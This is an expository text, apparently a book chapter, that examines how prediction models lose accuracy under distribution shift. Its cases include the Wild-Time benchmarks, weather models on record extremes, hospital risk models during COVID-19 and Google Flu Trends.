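In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) assembled six prediction tasks with data spanning 7 to 84 years. For each task, they trained a model on the earlier years, then compared its score on held-back cases from those years with its score on later ones. The results below are for ordinary training. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for the task of predicting deaths in hospital, which uses AUROC multiplied by 100.

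| Task | Years of data | Score, same years | Score, later years | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a school yearbook photo | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use from a satellite image | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| News category from a headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
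| Research field from a paper's title | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 20%, but the scores in the table give a mean loss of 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score. The loss for deaths in hospital is also uncertain, because the later score had a standard deviation of 9 points across repeated training runs.

To check whether later cases were simply harder to predict, Yao and colleagues also trained models on examples from both periods. They conclude from the comparison that the change in the data causes the drop. The clearest case is a task they left out of the final set, predicting how strongly a drug binds to a protein. The average score on later years was 0.724 when the training data included examples from those years and 0.357 when it did not.

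These experiments can't show how often models lose accuracy over time, because Yao and colleagues included only tasks with a substantial loss. They also required the change to be gradual, and dropped the drug task because its score fell suddenly in 2017. The experiments don't separate covariate shift from concept drift either. In the two hospital tasks, some of the loss could even come from a data-quality change rather than from new kinds of patients. The inputs are diagnosis and treatment codes, and US hospitals moved to a new edition of the coding system in October 2015, in the middle of the test years.

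As in the study by Vela and colleagues, models did not always get worse with age. The yearbook model, trained on photos up to about 1970, did better on students from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. Fashions can come back, or at least change in ways that lead a model trained on earlier ones to make fewer errors.

Yao and colleagues trained a model to sort rainfall into nine classes from 123 weather measurements, using about seven months of data from autumn to spring, and tested it on the following months up to August. It got 46.1% right, compared with 47.6% for a model trained on examples from the whole period. They saw no clear gap, so they excluded this task too.

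This is weak evidence that seasons are harmless, because the measurements come from many parts of the world. It is summer in Argentina during the European winter, so the training data probably included plenty of summer weather. A retailer with stores in only one country would not be protected by such a mix of seasons. The model also got fewer than half its answers right in either version, so it had less accuracy to lose.

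### Damaging the inputs on purpose

In an error-injection test, the tester runs past cases with known outcomes through a trained model, then damages one input and runs them again. Since the cases, labels and model are the same in both runs, the damage accounts for the whole difference in error.

Suppose a store forecasts strawberry sales with this rule:

forecast = 30 + 2 × temperature in °C + 3 × discount in %

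On a 20 °C day with a 10% discount, the forecast is 100. Here is the same day with four different faults:

| Fault | Temperature the model receives | Discount the model receives | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Temperature missing, software fills in 0 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Temperature missing, software fills in the average of 15 | 15 | 10 | 90 |
| Temperature in Fahrenheit | 68 | 10 | 196 |
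| Temperature and discount swapped | 10 | 20 | 110 |

The same missing value throws the forecast off by 40 punnets or by 10, depending on what the software puts in its place. Swapping the columns does almost no harm here only because of that day's temperature and discount. At 30 °C with no discount, the swap would raise the forecast from 90 to 120, and at 10 °C with a 10% discount it would change nothing. A useful test therefore needs to cover many days and record the worst errors as well as the average.

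The type of model matters just as much. A decision tree sorts past days into groups and forecasts a new day's sales as the average for its group. If it receives a temperature of 68, it groups the day with the hottest past days and forecasts perhaps 130, where the formula gives 196. The tree can never forecast more than the highest group average. This limits the damage from a wrong unit, but the tree would also forecast 130 in a real heat wave, no matter how hot it got or how many strawberries people wanted.

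The tester must also decide where to introduce the fault. Cameras process raw sensor data before a model receives a picture. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (2022) explicitly models that processing, so that a tester can change a step in it and produce images that a camera could really have taken. Similarly, if a day of a retailer's till records goes missing, the fault affects last week's total, the monthly average and every other feature that the pipeline computes from sales, so blanking one column in the finished table would understate the damage.

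### Face recognition and masks

When much of the public began wearing masks in 2020, face recognition software had been trained mostly on bare faces. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, studied 89 commercial algorithms built before the pandemic. Its researchers drew masks digitally on photos and tested whether each algorithm could match the result to an unmasked photo of the same person. Even the best algorithms had error rates between 5% and 50%.

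Adding the masks digitally let the researchers isolate their effect, whereas real photos of masked travellers would also have differed from the older ones in lighting, camera and pose. The design's main weakness is that a flat shape drawn on a photo only approximates folded cloth on a face. The full report, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (2020), gives the results for each algorithm. The researchers also varied the masks to see which properties mattered. Security Sales & Integration's *Face Masks Disrupt Facial Recognition Algorithms, NIST Study Finds* (2020) reports that accuracy fell as the mask covered more of the nose. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NIST examines effect of COVID-19 masks on facial recognition software* adds that errors were generally lower with round masks, and higher with black masks than with surgical blue ones,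 though the team didn't have time to test colour fully.

False negatives, in which a system fails to match two photos of the same person, rose. The Consortium reports a modest decline in false positives, in which a system matches photos of two different people. A fixed threshold could explain both changes. Suppose a system accepts any pair of photos with a similarity above 0.7. A mask hides part of the face and lowers the score of a traveller and her own passport photo from 0.8 to 0.65, so the gate stays shut. It also lowers the score of two strangers who look alike from 0.72 to 0.6, which removes a false positive. At a border gate, rejecting a genuine traveller is safer than admitting an impostor, but in 2020 a long queue of rejected travellers taking off their masks could have spread COVID-19.

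The follow-up, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (2020), came out in November and added algorithms that NIST had received after the pandemic began. In her summary, Ngan says the results are evidence that a number of developers had adapted their software to masks. Masks had therefore become a familiar input for part of the industry within about eight months. But NIST didn't know which developers had designed for masks, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of training on masked faces from other improvements made in the same months.

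### Removing the strongest storms

Masks hide information, whereas a record heat wave leaves the measurements intact but moves them outside the range of a model's training data. Weather forecasting is well suited to studying this because two very different kinds of model forecast the same events. A physics-based model calculates how the air will move, using equations that apply to record temperatures as much as to ordinary ones. An AI weather model learns from several decades of past weather and may have no good basis for forecasting anything more extreme than that.

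The direct test is to delete the strongest events from the training data and retrain the model. Sun and colleagues did this for tropical cyclones with the AI model FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). Zhang, Fischer and colleagues report in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026) that FourCastNet did substantially better on cyclones when its training data included the strongest events. Because Sun and colleagues controlled which storms were in the training data, this is good evidence that the missing storms caused the difference, although only for one model.

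Later AI models do well on cyclones in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tests three probabilistic models, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational form improved on the leading physics-based ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This doesn't contradict the deletion experiment, because the models were trained on decades of cyclones and their success may depend on the kind of storm that Sun and colleagues removed from the training data.

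A storm can also be unfamiliar without being unusually strong. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examines the tracks of cyclones from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather, an AI model, predicted tracks better overall than the physics-based models, but it fell short on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. A forecaster who looked only at the overall score would have missed this weakness.

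A model can sometimes make up for missing local data with data from elsewhere. GraphCast, another AI weather model, predicted Dubai's record rainfall of 2024 well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this can happen when a new event resembles past extremes in other regions. Similarly, a forecasting model trained on stores across Europe might handle Hamburg's first 40 °C day better than one trained only on Hamburg, because its training data include many such days in Seville.

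### Heat, cold and wind beyond the record

For *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, first published in 2025, Zhang and colleagues divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into about 244,000 grid cells. They found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in each cell for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heat wave can account for thousands of the heat records because it breaks records in many neighbouring cells at once.

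Researchers compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all days in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors. On days with record heat, cold or wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (the time between making a forecast and the moment it is for). The gap was widest in forecasts for the next few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

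The AI models also forecast too few records, and the further a heat record exceeded the old maximum, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The decision tree that forecasts 130 punnets in any heat has a similar limit. They expected probabilistic AI models to have similar problems because those models learn from the same historical data.

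Two replies in October 2026 dispute this. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) object that the three AI models forecast an average of the possible outcomes, while HRES forecasts one possible outcome. A comparison on record days alone favours models that forecast a single outcome.

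Suppose a physics-based model forecasts 44 °C on ten days. It is right on four, and on the other six the temperature reaches only 40 °C. An AI model that minimises squared error would forecast the mean, 41.6 °C, on all ten. If the old record is 42 °C, the AI model looks poor on the four record days, because it is 2.4 degrees too low while the physics-based model is exactly right. Over all ten days, however, the AI model's average squared error is 3.84 and the physics-based model's is 9.6.

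This can also explain why the shortfall grows. If temperatures of 40, 42 and 44 degrees are equally likely, the mean forecast is 42. That forecast is 1 degree too low on average when the temperature is 42 or higher, and 2 degrees too low when it is 44. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that even an ideal forecast of the mean has an error that grows this way, so the growing error doesn't prove that a model has a ceiling.

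To avoid selecting days by their outcome, Zhang and colleagues also compared GraphCast and HRES on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. But the result also depends on what counts as the true temperature. Weather stations don't cover every grid cell, so researchers use reconstructions that combine observations with a physics-based model. Two common ones are ERA5, a historical dataset, and the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts its forecasts. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES estimate, with only 317,268 appearing in both.

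Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and found that the result for temperature two days ahead depended on which dataset they treated as the truth. All three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when forecasts were checked against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when they were checked against its own estimate. For heat, the result still reversed in cases where both kinds of model had forecast a record. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records whichever dataset was used, so the claim that AI models underestimate record winds has held up better than the claim about temperature.

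### Ensembles of possible futures

Both replies then test probabilistic AI models. Each model produces an ensemble of several dozen forecasts, and the share that exceed the old record is used as the probability of a new one. If 16 of 64 forecasts exceed the record, the probability is 25%. The ensemble can therefore show a risk of a new record even when its average forecast is well below the old one.

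Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score 24% lower than the physics-based ensemble, and an operational version of GenCast had one 21% lower. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast.

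A simple statistical correction, fitted to earlier forecasts, cut the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%, so most of the gap on this measure came from a bias that forecasters already know how to reduce. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and its Brier score was only 14% better than the uncorrected ensemble's.

These figures use the HRES estimate as the truth, and both AI models were trained partly on that data. With ERA5 as the truth, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles again did better, but they still missed 50% to 52% of the records, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of the misses may occur because each forecast covers a whole grid cell, while a thermometer measures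 the air in one place.

Van Velthoven and colleagues went further beyond the old records when they tested four AI ensembles in 2022. Their score counts only the part of a forecast beyond a chosen threshold, but it covers every day, so false alarms also worsen the score. With the old heat record as the threshold, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based one two days ahead. The advantage grew to between 55% and 62% when they raised the threshold by two standard deviations of the yearly maximum for that place and month. For example, if the July record is 38 degrees and July maximums have a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, the new threshold is 41 degrees.

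Most of the improvement came from days without extreme heat, when the physics-based ensemble overestimated its probability, so the result does not prove that the models can extrapolate. Only 28 cases in the whole year passed the higher threshold, and neighbouring cells may have recorded the same heat wave. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's. The AI models were better at predicting when extreme heat would not happen, which is useful, but a model with a cap would be good at that too.

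Extreme cold provides better evidence of extrapolation. In the 203 cases that passed the equivalent threshold, all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one. WeatherNext 2 roughly halved the error score, from 0.74 to 0.38 degrees. Results for wind varied by model. One AI ensemble beat the physics-based one at every threshold and lead time, two lost their advantage on the most extreme winds in the longer forecasts, and a small version of GenCast did worse throughout.

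Even the results for cold don't show that these models can forecast conditions absent from all their training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in a model's global training data, as a record low in Texas might be an ordinary night in Minnesota. To test whether a model can extrapolate, researchers would have to remove similar events from the whole training set and retrain it, as Sun and colleagues did with cyclones. Wessel and colleagues suggest the same kind of experiment for the newer models.

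## Hospital models observed before and during COVID-19

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from an AI model that warned staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Nurses had reported more alerts than they could handle. The published figures show that alerts became much more frequent, but not whether they became less accurate, though later studies often cite this as a case of COVID-19 causing a deployed model to fail. Studies of other hospital models did measure accuracy, and their results range from a clear loss to a slight improvement.

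### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. The weights are fixed, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so the same patient record always gets the same score.

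The sepsis score runs from 0 to 100 and gives the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital committee that oversees such models, explains this in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Michigan's alert threshold is 6, and many other hospitals use 5 or 6.

Even if the score is perfectly calibrated, a patient who scores 6 has a 94% chance of not developing sepsis in that time. A hospital might accept so many false alarms because a missed case can be fatal. But a low threshold can make the number of alerts very sensitive to small changes. If a new illness raises every score on a ward by three points, all the patients who used to score 3, 4 or 5 will set off alerts. Since the weights were fixed, the additional alerts in 2020 must have come from a change in the patients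 or in their records.

### More alerts from fewer patients

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the data by the date of the first COVID-19 case, applied a threshold of 6 everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

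| Week starting, in days from the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From the week starting 21 days before the first COVID-19 case to the week starting 21 days after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, daily alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, around when the average share had more than doubled. Larger hospitals generally saw an increase, while smaller ones varied more.

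The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were no longer there. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced the same 953 alerts as before, and the share would have risen to 14%. But having fewer healthy patients can't increase the number of alerts, so the other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients with higher scores than those who would normally have been in those beds.

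### Were the additional alerts wrong?

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to a medical journal by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, calls the Michigan alerts spurious and attributes them to dataset shift, its term for distribution shift that makes a model perform worse. The letter mentions changes in patient demographics, which would be covariate shift, and a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. The second explanation is plausible, because a fever that might have pointed to a bacterial infection in January could easily have been COVID-19 in April. But the letter gives no data for either explanation.

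Singh co-wrote both the letter and the alert study, which came out four months later and is more cautious. The alert study did not measure accuracy, and it notes that the cancelled operations and the sicker patients who remained can explain the higher share of patients with alerts. More than a quarter of the patients in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so a model that warned about many of them might have been working correctly. Singh gives both explanations in the university's account. Nurses could have been overwhelmed either way, because accurate alerts also take time to handle.

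The model also had problems before the pandemic. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a test at a large academic hospital in which the model had an AUROC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and sent alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a Michigan study with the same miss rate and presents the pandemic explanation as one of the study's findings. The study can't have found this, because it used hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Many of the alerts that nurses found unhelpful in April 2020 might have been just as unhelpful a year earlier, when the model sent fewer.

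To settle the question, researchers would need each patient's score, inputs, COVID-19 test result and eventual diagnosis from both periods. There were 143 alerts during the pandemic for every 100 before it. Suppose 15 of every 100 alerts before the pandemic were followed by sepsis. If 21 or 22 of the 143 were too, the alerts were as accurate as before and staff had more sick patients. If only 15 were, the increase consisted entirely of false alarms.

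That comparison would not separate covariate shift from concept drift. The researchers would have to compare sepsis rates in the two periods among patients with similar temperatures, pulses and blood results. If 10% of these patients developed sepsis in both periods, the relation between the readings and sepsis had held and the mix of patients had changed, which is covariate shift. If the rate fell from 10% to 4%, the relation itself had changed, which is concept drift.

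The researchers would also have to decide what counts as sepsis. COVID-19 can itself cause organ failure, so an alert for a COVID-19 patient could be right if the aim is to find any sepsis but wrong if the aim is to find patients who need antibiotics. According to the alert study, many hospitals designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. An automatic label wouldn't settle this. For example, the 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues counts an infection as suspected if a doctor orders a culture and gives at least two doses of antibiotics. If doctors did both for COVID-19 patients as a precaution, many patients with no bacterial infection would have the label. The original model also used antibiotics as a feature, so the same precaution could have changed its score. Doctors would therefore need to read the charts and judge each case.

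The letter says the committee decommissioned the model, but this was not permanent. The 2026 validation found that all four of its health systems, including Michigan's, used the original model for live alerts until they introduced a new version. Michigan did so in late 2024. Tested alongside the new version, the original had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, depending on the site. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

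### A national model for US veterans

Researchers did have the outcomes for the Care Assessment Needs algorithm, a live model used by the Veterans Health Administration (VA). Every week, it estimates the chance that each of more than five million veterans will die or go into hospital within 90 days. The VA ranks the veterans by this estimate, and several of its offices treat the top tenth as high-risk.

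Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 with the original weights and compared them with outcomes by the following March. The results are therefore partly a reconstruction, especially for the years before the VA deployed this version in January 2019. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

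| Scores from December | Average predicted risk | Veterans who died or went into hospital | Share of the top tenth who did so | Share of all such cases found in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 18% | 48% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 19% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 16% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 14% | 48% |

The model ranked veterans about as well in 2020 as in 2016. In both years, the tenth of veterans with the highest predicted risk included 48% of those who died or went into hospital, and the area under the curve was stable. But calibration got worse, as the average prediction was almost exactly right in 2016 and about a quarter too high in 2020. Kolla and colleagues found that the model was miscalibrated for the veterans with the highest predicted risk.

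By the study's estimate, the model produced 18,288 more false positives in 2020 than in 2016. Nearly all of the increase arises because the VA always puts the highest-ranked tenth of veterans in the high-risk group, so when deaths and hospital stays become rarer, more of that group must be false positives. If the model had found the same share of cases as in 2016, the fall in the outcome rate alone would have reduced the share of correct flags from 18.2% to 14.4%. The actual share was 14.2%. This explanation also fits the study's finding that removing the features that had shifted and refitting the model did not reduce the loss in performance.

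Kolla and colleagues link the deterioration to the pandemic, but the timing only partly supports this. The largest fall, from 18% to 16%, was between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019. The 90 days after the later scores ended in March 2020, so lockdowns or cancelled operations could have affected only the last few weeks. Something else probably reduced the number of recorded cases that winter. The further fall to 14% by the next year is easier to attribute to COVID-19.

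The errors also affected a measure that VA offices monitor, the share of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit. This share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, but the share of false positives among the high-risk veterans who had a visit rose from 61% to 69%. A false positive here is a veteran who stayed alive and out of hospital for 90 days, so the visit may still have been worthwhile.

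### Missing blood tests and small samples

Doctors use another live model to choose cancer patients for early conversations about the care they would want near the end of life. According to *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the model became substantially worse at identifying high-risk patients during the pandemic and did not recover, though its calibration and overall ranking of patients did not get markedly worse. The decline may have happened because patients had fewer laboratory tests.

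A model can miss more high-risk patients and still be well calibrated. Suppose doctors start a conversation with patients whose predicted risk of death is above 40%. With a blood test, the model would score ten patients at 50% and ten others at 10%. Without the test, it can't distinguish the two groups and scores all 20 patients at 30%. About six of the 20 die, as predicted, so the model is still calibrated, but no patient scores above 40% and no doctor starts a conversation. If this happens to only a small share of patients, the overall AUROC barely changes.

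Some live results are more encouraging. A University of Michigan model that predicts infections ranked patients only slightly less accurately in live use in 2020–21 than on records from the year before. Epifano, Glass and colleagues (2023) report in *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* that their models for intensive care patients maintained their performance without retraining. However, they collected data on only 59 patients in 2021 and 25 in 2023, and recorded the outcome for just 43 of them. If ten of the 43 had died, an AUROC of 0.85 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.69 to 1, which is too wide to show whether performance had changed. The hospital also started using the models in January 2021, so there are no live results from before the pandemic to compare with.

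### Emergency admissions in Southampton

Most other studies replay hospital records through a model that staff were not using at the time. Replays leave out alert fatigue, but they avoid a problem with live models, where a sepsis alert can look like a false alarm if a nurse responds to it and the treatment works.

Duckworth and colleagues trained their model to predict which emergency department patients the hospital would admit, using 40,309 visits from about half a year starting in April 2019. Its AUROC was 0.856 on visits before the UK lockdown and 0.826 on the 4,726 visits between the start of lockdown and the end of April 2020. The confidence intervals don't overlap, so this small drop is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also unlikely to be seasonal, because the weekly results were stable until the pandemic, even though the training data included little or no winter, and the lockdown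 visits were in spring, which the training data covered.

A change in the mix of patients could explain the whole drop in AUROC at Southampton. Suppose 52% of the patients whom the hospital sends home have minor injuries, and the model always ranks them below admitted patients. The other 48% are harder to judge, and the model ranks them below admitted patients 70% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.7 = 0.856. If people with minor injuries start to stay away and their share falls to 42%, the AUROC becomes 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.7 = 0.826. This is the same drop as in Southampton, even though the model ranks each kind of patient as well as before.

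The model got worse during COVID-19 by raising more false alarms. When Duckworth and colleagues set the threshold so that the model found 75% of admissions both before and during the pandemic, it wrongly predicted admission for a larger share of the patients who went home during the pandemic. Average precision summarises the share of predicted admissions that are correct across different thresholds. It improved because the hospital was admitting a larger share of patients, which makes any prediction of admission more likely to be right. A hospital that monitored only average precision would have concluded that the model was getting better.

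### Deaths around surgery in Munich

Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, predicted which surgical patients at a Munich hospital would die. They trained one model on patients from before the pandemic and another on patients from the same period plus the first wave. The results below are for their models built from decision trees.

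| Period | Deaths in the test data | AUROC, trained before the pandemic | AUROC, trained with the first wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | About 177 | 0.951 | – |
| First wave | 22 | 0.914 | – |
| After the first wave | 61 | 0.931 | 0.907 |
| Second wave | 125 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| After the second wave | 65 | 0.944 | 0.937 |

The drop in the first wave is based on 22 deaths, and its confidence interval runs from 0.871 to 0.957, so it could be chance. The rise in false alarms is better established. At a fixed threshold, the older model wrongly predicted death for 7.3% of survivors before the pandemic and 10.6% in the first wave, when surgeons were operating on older and sicker patients and more emergencies. The figure fell to 6.8% afterwards without retraining.

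Andonov and colleagues warn against retraining too early, because the model whose training data included the first wave performed worse immediately afterwards. The decline was larger for a neural network, which had an AUROC of 0.747, compared with 0.907 for the version trained only on earlier patients. The warning is sensible, since a refitted model can learn from conditions that are about to end, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Only 2% of the patients in the second training set came from the first wave. The refitted tree model was already worse on held-back patients from its own period, 98% of whom had surgery before the pandemic, with an AUROC of 0.923 compared with 0.951 for the original. Andonov and colleagues had also tuned each model separately, and the second used 275 features instead of 587. A second refit without the first-wave patients would have shown whether those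 patients caused the decline. Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, later studied training methods meant to prevent such losses.

### Models that stayed stable

In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) retrospectively tested six models at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a centre for heart disease and diabetes. Each hospital had one model for predicting sepsis, one for delirium and one for acute kidney injury. They trained the models on data up to 2017 or 2018 and tested them on later years up to 2021. No model's AUROC changed significantly from year to year. At the heart centre, the sepsis model's AUROC went from 0.974 in 2019 to 0.984 in 2021, and it missed fewer cases during the pandemic with no increase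 in false alarms.

Calibration was less stable. At the community hospital, the predicted probabilities for sepsis and delirium differed from the observed frequencies, particularly when the predicted risk was high. The sepsis model there also flagged a larger share of patients every year, rising from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although about 1.7% of patients had sepsis in both years. The increase began before COVID-19, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think the growing number of observations in patient records probably caused it. If so, a change in record-keeping caused more false alarms at that hospital than the pandemic did.

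They report no surge in alerts during the pandemic, but yearly figures could easily hide one. If the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 22% for six weeks, roughly as it did in the US hospitals, and then returned to normal, the average for the year would be 10.5%. Also, the labels for sepsis and delirium were diagnosis codes from the end of the hospital stay, with no time of onset, so the models could get credit for an alert that came after doctors had recognised the illness.

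Two studies from 2026 also test models on pandemic records. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* reports an area under the curve of 0.88 in development, 0.84 for patients during the pandemic and 0.82 at seven other hospitals. Moving to new hospitals reduced accuracy slightly more than COVID-19 did. In *From microbial dynamics to risk prediction*, a model trained on data from 2018 and 2019 to predict infections among rehabilitation patients kept an area under the curve of about 0.71 on data from 2020 to 2025. The infection rate and the main features had not changed significantly, so the pandemic data were a weak test of this model.

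## Influenza, electricity and economic forecasts observed through shocks

Few outsiders can check a hospital model, because the patient records needed are private. But official bodies publish how many Americans see a doctor with flu symptoms, how much electricity France uses and how fast the US economy grows, so anyone can measure the errors of a model that predicts one of these figures. The wait for the figures ranges from a day for electricity to several months for economic growth.

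### How Google chose its flu searches

Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, estimated the percentage of visits to US doctors that were for influenza-like illness, which roughly means a fever with a cough or sore throat. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes this percentage every week from a network of doctors' reports, but one to two weeks late. People with flu often search for it online, so Google hoped to use these searches to produce a nowcast, an estimate of the present, within about a day.

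The engineers took the 50 million most common US search queries and calculated what share of all searches each one made up, week by week. They tested how well each query on its own matched the CDC's figures in nine regions, ranked the queries, and found that adding up the top 45 gave the best fit. The final model was

logit(I) = α × logit(Q) + error

where I is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the combined share of the 45 queries, α is a fitted number and logit(p) means ln(p/(1 − p)). When both shares are small, a given percentage rise in these searches always produces about the same percentage rise in the estimate, whatever made people search.

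*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) points out that the engineers searched 50 million queries for matches to only 1,152 data points. If just one query in 10,000 followed the flu by coincidence, there would be 5,000 coincidental candidates for the final 45 queries. The risk of coincidental matches was especially high because flu usually comes in winter, as do many other things. Searches about high school basketball, for example, ranked in the top 100, though not in the final 45.

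Medical queries can track winter rather than flu, just as basketball queries can, but they are harder to recognise as irrelevant. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, sorted the queries by topic. Complications of flu, such as pneumonia (often misspelled "pnumonia"), made up 42% of the original model's search volume. Related diseases such as strep throat made up 16% and antibiotics 12%, while flu symptoms made up only 8%. People get pneumonia and sore throats in winter with or without flu. Because flu also came every winter in the training data, an algorithm could not separate queries that tracked flu from queries that tracked the season. Lazer and co-authors call the resulting model "part flu detector, part winter detector".

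The engineers also had no summer data to separate the two, because the CDC published no figures for weeks outside the flu season. The engineers therefore fitted the model without those weeks, although it produced estimates all year.

### A flu wave in spring

In April 2009 a new strain of H1N1 influenza reached the United States, just as the normal season was ending. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with official data over ten seasons. In the spring wave, flu-like illness peaked at 2.7% of doctor visits nationally, but Google's estimate never went above 1.5%. The weekly excess over the normal level, summed across the wave, was 10.3 percentage points in the CDC data and 0.3 in Google's.

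The gap was even larger in New York City, where the peak was 14.3% in the city's data and 1.4% in Google's. This comparison exaggerates the error somewhat, because the city's figure covered emergency departments and Google's covered the whole state.

Despite this, Olson and colleagues found that the estimates and the CDC figures had an R² of 0.91 during the wave, which normally suggests an excellent model. R² measures how closely two series follow a straight line, whatever its slope. If the true figures are 2%, 4% and 8% and the estimates are 1.0%, 1.2% and 1.6%, R² is a perfect 1, though the last estimate is too low by a factor of five. Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, reported a correlation of only 0.29 for nearly the same months, but they left out two weeks of intense media attention around the start of May. That omission probably explains most of the disagreement,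 and a measure that depends so heavily on two weeks is a poor way to judge a flu model.

Cook and colleagues suggest three reasons for the miss. People searched less for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, they may use different words for an illness in summer, and those with mild symptoms may have gone to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic. The last would raise the CDC's percentage, which is the label, without any rise in infections.

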